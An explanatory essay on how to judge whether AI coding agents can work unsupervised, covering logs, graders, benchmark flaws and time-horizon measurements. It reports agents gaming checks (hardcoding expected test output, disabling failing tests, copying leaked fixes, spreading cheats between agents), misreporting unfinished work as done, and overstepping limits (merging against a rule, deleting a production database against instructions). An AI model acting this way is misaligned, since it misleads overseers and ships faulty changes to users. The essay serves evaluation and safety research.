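# Logs, task-completion rates and repeatable runs as evidence that AI coding agents can work unsupervised

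## What can be measured when a coding agent works alone

An AI coding agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. A person describes a task in plain language, and the agent searches the code, makes changes, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Some developers now leave agents to do this unsupervised. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts an agent on eight code repositories five times a day to sort bug reports, repair failing builds and write new features. Holloran still reads every proposed change before merging it into the shared version of the code. Other teams have begun to merge changes without this review. Before doing so, a team needs some evidence about how the agent behaves when no one checks its work.

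Suppose a company's payments service depends on an outside library for handling amounts of money, and the library has a new major version. At the end of the day, an engineer tells an agent to upgrade the library throughout the service's repository, fix whatever breaks, and merge the change once the tests pass, and then goes home. The example is invented, but the arrangement is an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes optional settings under which Claude Code tries to repair failing checks and tries to merge once all checks pass.

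### One run, from instruction to final message

The program around the model is called the harness or, in some papers, the scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent works, and other agents follow much the same pattern. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the engineer's instruction and lists the tools the model may call, its permissions and its working folder. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists every file using the old library. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

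An agent upgrading a library across a large repository might repeat this loop hundreds of times. It edits a file, runs the tests, finds that eleven fail, opens the library's release notes, and edits again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, such as "I upgraded the library and merged the change." Bolin describes the work as complete from the agent's perspective at that point, but the loop itself does not check whether anyone else would consider it complete.

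The environment is everything the commands can touch: the machine, the files, the installed software versions, the network, and in this case the main branch of the payments code. A run is one attempt at the task, from instruction to final message. Its trajectory is the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. The log is the part of all this that somebody stored, and it can hold less than the trajectory. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, Bolin's harness replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted. An engineer who kept only the last prompt of the night would then be missing much of what led up to it.

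The last part is the grader, which decides whether the agent completed the task. It can be a set of tests, a human reviewer or another model. The tests are the only grader when the agent works overnight in the payments repository. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the upgrade, the outcome is the state of the main branch in the morning and whether the service still charges customers the right amounts.

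The same guide notes that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. A model's success rate in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in another.

### Capability and reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all, while reliability is how consistently it does the task and whether its failures are harmless. Anthropic's capability tests start with tasks that the agent mostly fails, which leaves room to improve. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, engineers add the tasks to a suite that they run continuously to check that the agent can still do them reliably.

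An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that have the same success rate but would be very different to work with. For example, two agents might each succeed 60% of the time, but one always completes the same six tasks out of ten and fails the other four, while the other has a 60% chance on every task, every time. A team can learn which tasks the first agent fails and assign them to a person. If it breaks only upgrades that also change the database, a person can do those. With the second agent, the team can learn only the average success rate.

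Failures also differ in severity. In another of the paper's examples, two agents manage files and both complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a document, and someone corrects the mistake in seconds. The second has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to reconstruct. The examples are hypothetical, but the paper also cites a real case in which the AI assistant on Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database against explicit instructions.

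Rabanser and colleagues turned these ideas into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. One of the study's two benchmarks tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and the other simulates customer service. The study gives a good reason to measure the reliability of coding agents separately from their capability, but it does not provide that measurement because neither benchmark covers software engineering.

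According to the paper, the distinction would disappear if models improved until agents never failed, because an agent that never fails is reliable by definition, but current agents are nowhere near that point. How near they would have to come depends heavily on what happens to a bad change after the agent makes it.

### Reviewed work and unsupervised work

For safety purposes, work is unsupervised when its result takes effect before a person has checked it, whether or not anyone was watching at the time. Holloran's agents run alone, but their work is supervised because a person approves everything they produce. The payments upgrade is unsupervised because it is merged before the engineer reads about it.

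Permissions determine whether an agent works alone, but written instructions may not. In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026) describes a repository file with a rule that agents must never merge. An agent merged a change on 24 September despite the rule. Four days later Grazier moved the rule to the server, which now rejects agents' attempts to merge, and no agent has merged since.

The same success rate means different things on the two sides of this line. Rabanser and colleagues give the case of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, and conclude that it may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system." Some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the agent's success rate and *c* the share of faulty changes that a reviewer catches. The share of all changes that reach the live service with a fault in them is then

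(1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*).

If *p* is 90% and a reviewer catches four faults in five, 2 changes in 100 go wrong in production. Without a reviewer, *c* is zero and 10 in 100 go wrong. The faults also do more harm, because a bad merge in a payments service may overcharge customers for hours before anyone notices, whereas a bad proposal wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Since the failures are unpredictable, nobody can identify the ten faulty changes beforehand and hold them back.

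The assumed value of *c* may be too high for many teams. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) opens with a reviewer looking over a compact summary of changes after a run whose tests have passed. The record may not establish whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. For a tired reviewer who approves forty upgrades in an afternoon, *c* is not far from zero.

Human review is also scarce, which is the main reason to do without it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that estimates the risk of each change and merges the safer ones without waiting for a human reviewer. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. Engineers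 later reversed these at a third of the rate for other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so one would expect lower rates even if the automated review added nothing. The total also includes changes written by people and by fixed scripts, not just by agents.

Even so, automatic approval of code changes is spreading. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the open-source project PyTorch now lets an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code-analysis company Sonar describe similar schemes in which people still review risky changes.

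If an agent fails rarely enough, the pattern of its failures stops mattering. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the bar for autonomous work in high-stakes settings at 99.9% to 99.999%. They expect each additional nine to be about as hard to gain as the one before. The range is their judgement, not a finding, but it is more plausible at high volume. RADAR now handles more than 25,000 changes a day. At that volume, a 99.9% success rate would let through about 25 faulty changes a day, and 99.999% would let through about one every four days. A company that merges one library upgrade a month could reasonably accept a lower success rate if it can undo a bad upgrade quickly.

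### Completion rates, repeated runs and logs

Older branches of engineering would give the payments company a single number for reliability, defined as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that nobody can yet compute this probability for an AI agent. The calculation requires an agreed definition of failure, but an agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe route. It also requires a known distribution of demands, but an agent may meet any instruction, tool or web page. Finally, operating conditions must be fixed, but the software and data around an agent keep changing.

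Engineers have three kinds of partial evidence that a coding agent can work unsupervised, but no number that measures this directly. A completion rate is the share of a set of tasks that a grader marks as done, and it measures how often the agent succeeds at that kind of work. Repeated runs of one task show whether a success would happen again. If engineers can also re-execute a stored run, they can change one step to find out why the run went as it did. A log records what the agent did in a particular run.

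In the morning, the engineer finds the upgrade on the main branch and sees that the tests passed. In its final message, the agent reports that the full test suite ran and that behaviour is unchanged. The agent has completed 90% of past upgrades.

An upgrade that passes its tests once may not pass them again. Some tests may call a bank's trial server that happened to respond the first time, or the next installation may fetch a slightly different release of the library. The agent varies too, and a second attempt at the same upgrade might take another route and break something. Jarmak gives a measured example of how much one attempt can mislead. In a single round of testing, one agent configuration beat another by 0.054 across a small family of five tasks and by 0.300 on one of them. When Jarmak ran all five tasks three times with each configuration, the overall lead shrank to 0.0035, too small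 to distinguish from zero. The 0.300 lead, which had come from one unusually low score, disappeared.

Repeated runs can also miss a fault that the grader doesn't check for. Suppose the old library rounded half a cent up and the new version rounds it to the nearest even cent. A fee of 12.5 cents used to become 13 cents and now becomes 12. If every test in the repository uses whole cents, every test still passes. The engineer could run the upgrade ten times and get the same fault each time, and the completion rate would count all ten runs as successes.

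If the log kept the results of tool calls, it would include the release notes that the agent opened during the night, with the line about rounding. To notice the problem, someone would have to read that far and know that the payments service depends on the old rounding rule.

Jarmak advises engineers to treat an agent's own account of its work as a claim that still needs verification, and reports a test in which one model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. In the payments case, the engineer can use the log to check whether the agent ran the full test suite, as it reported, or ran one folder of tests after switching off two that failed. Neither the completion rate nor another ten runs would show this about the change now on the main branch. But the log covers only one night's work, so even if every line is in order, the engineer learns very little from it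 about how often the next hundred upgrades will go wrong.

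## How a task is judged complete

The 90% completion rate in the payments example is only as accurate as the grader's verdicts, and a grader can pass broken upgrades or reject sound ones.

### From a finished run to a verdict

Many published success rates for coding agents come from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark made from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects, or from later benchmarks that follow its method. The agent receives the text of a bug report and the code as it was before the fix. When the agent stops, the harness saves the agent's edits as a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove.

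According to the SWE-bench documentation, the grader then prepares a clean container, an isolated machine image holding the old version of the repository. It applies the patch, runs the tests, decides from the results whether the patch resolves the bug, and writes a report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is gone. The other passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means the patch broke something else. The agent has to pass both sets without seeing them.

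Evaluators can also make sure that an agent doesn't pass because it weakened a test. *Pairing Matters* (2026), a comparison of lightweight agents, removes edits to tests and to some configuration files from every patch before grading it.

Some runs end without a pass or fail result. SWE-bench records an error when the patch does not apply, the container does not start or the run times out. Jarmak would block the change when the testing equipment fails, but would not count this against the agent. Evaluators should still count these errors, because a sample that loses many runs to them no longer represents the agent's work. Jarmak also warns against trusting a test program's success code on its own, since some programs return success after finding no tests to run.

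The overnight grader in the payments repository is much weaker than SWE-bench's. The tests are in the repository that the agent is editing, so the agent can read and change them. It may have to change some, because the new library version may rename functions that the tests call. Discarding every test edit would therefore mean rejecting some correct upgrades, but if all edits are allowed, the agent can disable a failing test.

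### Submitting work and completing it

Teams that run agents on real work rarely have a hidden test for each fix, so they often check whether the agent finished and submitted a patch. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) measured how poorly this substitutes for a hidden test. The study covers 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. In 1,000 of the runs, four models each attempted every task five times. Mehta used the other 750 to test extra instructions.

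GPT-5, the model in Jarmak's example, submitted a patch in all 250 of its ordinary runs, and 44% of the patches passed the tests. Llama 4 Maverick submitted in 99% of its runs and resolved 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted in only 70% and resolved 50%. Ranking the models by submissions would have put Gemini last, below two models that solved fewer tasks.

On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs, and every patch failed. The five patches for each of these tasks were far more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, and Mehta concludes that the model kept misreading the bug report in the same way. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because any two attempts at one bug tend to touch the same code. Still, a team that took consistent behaviour as a sign of competence would have wrongly trusted GPT-5 on these 19 tasks.

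Extra instructions barely changed GPT-5's success rate. It rose from 44.4% to 46.0% when Mehta told the model to state its understanding of the bug before editing, and was 44.0% when Mehta told it to write a failing test first. Mehta also gave the agents reports of already-fixed bugs, where the right response was to submit nothing. Each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of these runs.

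The models in that study are now old, but newer agents also submit wrong work as finished. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, chains of 20 requests on the same codebase. The agents submitted their work on each request once their own tests passed, but hidden tests confirmed only 66% to 84% of the requests, depending on the model. Nobody told the agents when a request had failed, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small model likewise submitted a patch in 93% of the runs where it had not solved the task.

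### How grader errors change a success rate

Let *p* be the agent's true success rate, *s* the share of correct work that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong work that it passes. Correct work that passes makes up *sp* of all runs, and wrong work that passes makes up *f*(1 − *p*). The observed success rate is the sum:

observed rate = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

Suppose the payments agent attempts 100 upgrades and gets 80 right, and the tests pass 95% of correct upgrades and 20% of wrong ones. The tests pass 76 correct upgrades and 4 wrong ones, 80 in total, so the observed success rate of 80% equals the true rate. Comparing the two rates would not reveal that 4 of the 80 accepted upgrades (5%) are wrong and 4 of the 20 rejected ones are correct.

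With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate is 80%. The same tests give very different results on easier or harder work:

| True success rate | Observed success rate | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 1% |
| 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 50% | 58% | 17% |
| 20% | 35% | 46% |

If accepted work merges automatically, everything in the last column goes live. If a team checked its tests on easy upgrades and then gave the agent hard ones, nearly half of the merged changes could be faulty, even though the tests had not changed.

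A team that knows *s* and *f* can work back to the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

People have to check samples of both accepted and rejected work to estimate *s* and *f*. The correction fails when *s* and *f* are close, because the division then magnifies small errors in the estimates. Both *s* and *f* are averages over tasks, so they may not hold for a particular task. For the upgrade with the rounding fault, *f* is 100%, however good the tests are on other tasks.

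### What tests, reviewers and model judges miss

Tests check only what their writers put in them, and they sometimes require things that the task description does not. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. For example, the tests for a change to a code-diagramming tool import a function called `get_annotation`. The description does not give that name, so a correct solution that calls the function anything else will fail.

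OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, not counting any flawed tasks among those OpenAI did not audit. Flawed tests probably also explain some of the gap between GPT-5's 100% and its 44% in Mehta's results. No model solved 8 of Mehta's 50 tasks, and a test that required a name the task never mentioned would produce the pattern Mehta found, with similar patches failing every time.

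Weak tests cause the opposite error: an incomplete fix could pass. After the first audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature.

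METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgement of maintainers, who decide what enters a project. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches from agents without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that they would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's merge rate by 68%, so an agent whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

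Half is too high an estimate of how many passing patches would do damage, because some were rejected only for being verbose or ignoring the project's style. Others failed to fix the bug or broke other code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes the problems with patches in a smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests. METR read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had an error in its core function. METR estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of repair. The sample is tiny and the model is old, but the results suggest that much of what tests miss is unfinished work that a later developer has to clean up.

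The 2026 study also looked for good patches that the tests had rejected, and found them on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit covered the tasks where such errors are most likely, so the two results do not conflict.

Human reviewers can notice a bad design that no test covers, but they also reject some work that their own projects once accepted. Maintainers in the study approved 68% of such work. That figure may have been lower because they could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and were judging old issues.

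A model judge is cheap enough to run on every change, but it may not be accurate. Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished implementations were correct, and the models were right 53% of the time. On an equal mix of right and wrong code, that would put *s* only six points above *f*, which is too close for any useful correction. Agreement between two judges adds little assurance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them, but because both pass so many, they would agree on 82 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Jarmak also cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an agent assessed its own work and claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the rounds brought no gain or made things worse.

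### Leaked answers

An agent can also pass good tests by copying somebody else's fix. Benchmarks made from old bugs in public projects allow this because the fixes are already on the web and may also be in the model's training data. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, measured how often agents look up the answer during a run. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, in which a second model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged whether the agent had worked out the fix or retrieved it. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs. The agent usually found the merged change on the public web, and less often searched the repository's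 history for the later version that fixed the bug.

In 2026 Cursor reran the benchmark after deleting the history and blocking nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people compare coding agents, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's model lost more than any other on this benchmark. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, because agents looked for answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping, a natural instruction for an overnight run.

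The retrieved runs make up about 55% of all the tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus 4.8 could apparently solve most of those bugs by itself and copied the fix anyway. An engineer who found and used a published fix would be doing the job well, but the higher score is a misleading forecast for private code such as the payments service, where nobody has published an answer.

### Reward hacking

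Reward hacking means satisfying the grader without doing the task it was meant to check. In one of Cursor's runs, the agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message directly into its code. A payments agent that turned off two failing tests and then merged its code would also be reward hacking. Reward hacking raises *f* in the formula, and raises it most on hard tasks, where an honest attempt would have failed.

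Cheating is common on long tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* found that the agent had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours. Cheating can also make a measurement useless. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model can handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs with cheating.

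Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably prevent it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

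The error formula assumes that runs are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this can be badly wrong when agents see each other's work. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave each of 20,111 agents a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Passing the faulty test was therefore a sign of cheating, which Vaid confirmed by having other models read the code.

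Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the system marked "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. In teams, 33% of agents cheated even before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence. The payments engineer's instruction to merge the change once the tests pass is similar.

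Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, a model reviewed every submission and approved just 1 of 172 cheats, a far better record than the 53% that Cuadron and Gupta measured, perhaps because this kind of cheating is easy to see in the code. But 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always marked "rejected", also cheated. In another experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, and copying fell from 96% to 68%.

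Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings.

Most of these agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Cheating also carried over to new work mainly within the same conversation, where 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first problem had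 shown them an empty file. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. A team can therefore reduce the carry-over by starting each task in a new conversation.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, which leaves open how often one would appear by itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where nobody planted one. The agents were writing mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One of them found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The system stored every accepted proof in a shared library, and other agents found the trick there while looking for good techniques. Hacks can spread through a code repository in the same way. If one agent merges a hack, agents that later read the code have an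 accepted example to follow.

### Remedies and their limits

Private tasks are the best protection against leaked answers. METR uses some in its evaluations and gives them only to model providers that agree not to keep the data. A company can make its own set from changes its developers have already merged. Jarmak cautions that a team can learn less from a small private set with weak tests than from a mature public benchmark, and that a few dozen tasks are too few to detect small differences between agents. Outsiders also cannot inspect a private test for the kinds of flaws OpenAI found in public ones.

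Evaluators can also make the grader harder to cheat. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of difficult computer tasks, keeps the grader in a separate container that the agent cannot reach. Before accepting a task, the organisers have an agent try to cheat on it, and experts check that the tests match the instructions. The organisers also store what each agent produced, so they can grade it again after correcting a test. Version 3.0 launched with 74 tasks. For version 4.0, the organisers fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because solutions had become public.

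For runs that pass, evaluators can search for signs of cheating and read the suspicious ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, with models, keyword searches and people flagging possible reward hacking. Several reviewers then decide whether to change each score. The evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which is acceptable for a published measurement but far too slow for a nightly merge. The reviewers' decisions are sometimes debatable. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), some agents tried to read stored answers that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking but admitted the label was uncertain. Cheating is easiest to recognise when a model openly describes what it is doing, and METR expects that it may trust its manual review less as models change.

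For working systems, Vaid advises accepting a change only after it passes hidden tests. The payments team could keep a file of past transactions and their correct charges on a machine that the agent cannot read or change, and compare the upgraded service's charges with that file before every merge. An agent could not pass this check by editing the repository's tests. The check would catch the rounding fault only if the file included a fee that ends in half a cent.

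## Success rates and the length of the task

Even with a perfect grader, the payments agent's 90% success rate would depend on which upgrades engineers had given it. Suppose it succeeds on 98% of short upgrades and 58% of long ones. If four in five past upgrades were short, the average is 90%. A team that then gave it only long upgrades would see a 58% success rate, even though the agent and the tests hadn't changed.

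METR measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level. That length is the agent's time horizon. METR usually reports it for success rates of 50% and 80%.

### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically graded tasks. One task, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Another takes 56 minutes and involves writing a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. A third takes eight hours and involves speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by a factor of 30.

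METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

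The original study ran each agent about eight times on each task, while METR now does six runs. After the review for reward hacking, each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, such as speed, the agent passes if it reaches a threshold that METR sets from human performance.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

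predicted success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon and *b* is the slope. When a task is as long as *h*, the ratio *t* / *h* is 1 and the predicted success rate is one half. The larger *b* is, the more steeply the predicted rate falls around *h*. METR chooses the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

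### From 50% to 99%

Solving the same equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The table below is an illustrative calculation that assumes a ratio of five and a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the longest in METR's November 2026 results. At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/*b*) must equal 1/5, which makes *b* about 0.86.

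| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 32 seconds |

The payments agent's 90% success rate fits this curve if each of its upgrades would take a skilled newcomer about two hours. Rabanser and colleagues require at least 99.9% for high-stakes autonomous work, which on this curve would rule out any task longer than about half a minute.

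The lower rows are far less certain than the upper ones. The 99% horizon would be 16 minutes if the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon, and 4 minutes if it were a sixth. The choice of curve matters as much. In a March 2026 analysis of its own method, METR also tried a Weibull curve, which comes from the statistics of survival times, and found that it predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic. A Weibull curve drawn through the same 50% and 80% points gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, half the logistic figure. In another variant, METR assumed that an agent's success rate never exceeds 99.5%, however easy the task, which means there is no 99.9% horizon.

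METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and very short tasks are harder to design and time. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If one task in a hundred has a test that rejects correct work, a perfect agent scores 99%. OpenAI's audits found a far larger share of faulty tasks than that in well-known benchmarks.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. In the 2025 study, they doubled every 207 and 204 days, respectively. The formula implies the same growth rate at every success rate if the slope *b* stays constant, since every horizon is then a fixed fraction of *h*. METR's March analysis offers some support for a constant slope, because a version of the model with one slope for all agents predicted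 unseen results better than the version in use. But this evidence comes mostly from tasks that agents fail fairly often. The rare failures on easy tasks, which determine the 99% horizon, may have other causes and may not decline at the same pace.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months over that period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found faster growth since 2023, with the horizon doubling every 131 days. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes.

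Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes guessing in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and concluding by March that this forecast was much too low.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Cotra's January guess therefore looks rather good after all, although the comparison is loose because the tasks changed. If the pace continued and the slope stayed the same, the illustrative 99% horizon would grow from eight minutes to eight hours in about 21 months.

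METR also added tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the researchers found none of the designs useful. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

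Developers can train a model extensively on tasks that a program can check, because the program grades each attempt immediately. Training is harder when a good result is hard to define or takes months to confirm. A library upgrade contains both kinds of work. If the agent calls a renamed function incorrectly, a failing test reveals the mistake immediately. But deciding whether to keep the old rounding rule requires knowing the company's contracts, and the agent gets no feedback on its choice. A horizon measured on checkable tasks is therefore a better guide to how the agent will handle the first kind of work than the second.

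### Why longer tasks fail more often

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built a benchmark to measure how results change with task length. It has 396 tasks in four bands of estimated human time: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Each band has equal numbers of tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-source models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs.

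A short software task might be fixing a bug in a single function, and a very long one might be moving a codebase from Python 2 to Python 3. The main score gives partial credit. In a task about inefficient database queries, an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. The average software score fell from 0.90 for tasks in the shortest length band to 0.44 for those in the longest.

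Partial credit makes this decline look smaller than it would be for unsupervised work. An agent that found the cause and cut the number of queries, but corrupted the data and failed the tests, would score 0.60 even though its change would be unfit to merge. In document processing, the score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The time a task takes a person was a good predictor of difficulty in software but almost useless in document processing, where a long job may consist of many easy steps.

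Some models moved several places in the ranking between medium and very long tasks, so results on medium tasks are a poor basis for choosing an agent for long ones. The strongest models' success rates also varied more from task to task on long tasks than on short ones, with at least 2.37 times the variance, compared with at most 1.26 times for mid-level models. Khanal and colleagues consider this a sign of capability. Weaker models probably show less variation because they fail nearly all the long tasks. A single average is therefore least informative for the agents a team would most want to use on long tasks.

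The study also looked for what it calls meltdowns, in which an agent stops making coherent progress. It flagged a run when the mix of tools over five steps suddenly became more disordered, and found this in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. Khanal and colleagues count looping as a form of meltdown, but this measure would miss an agent that keeps repeating one command, because repetition lowers disorder. A harness with added memory did not improve the long-task score of any of the ten models.

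One explanation for the decline is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a fatal mistake. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and any failed step ruins the run, the agent completes 85% of runs with 8 steps but only 52% of runs with 32. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that nine models all did worse as runs grew longer, except on tasks that were trivial for them. It warns that a pass at a benchmark's usual length reveals "almost nothing about what happens twenty steps further out".

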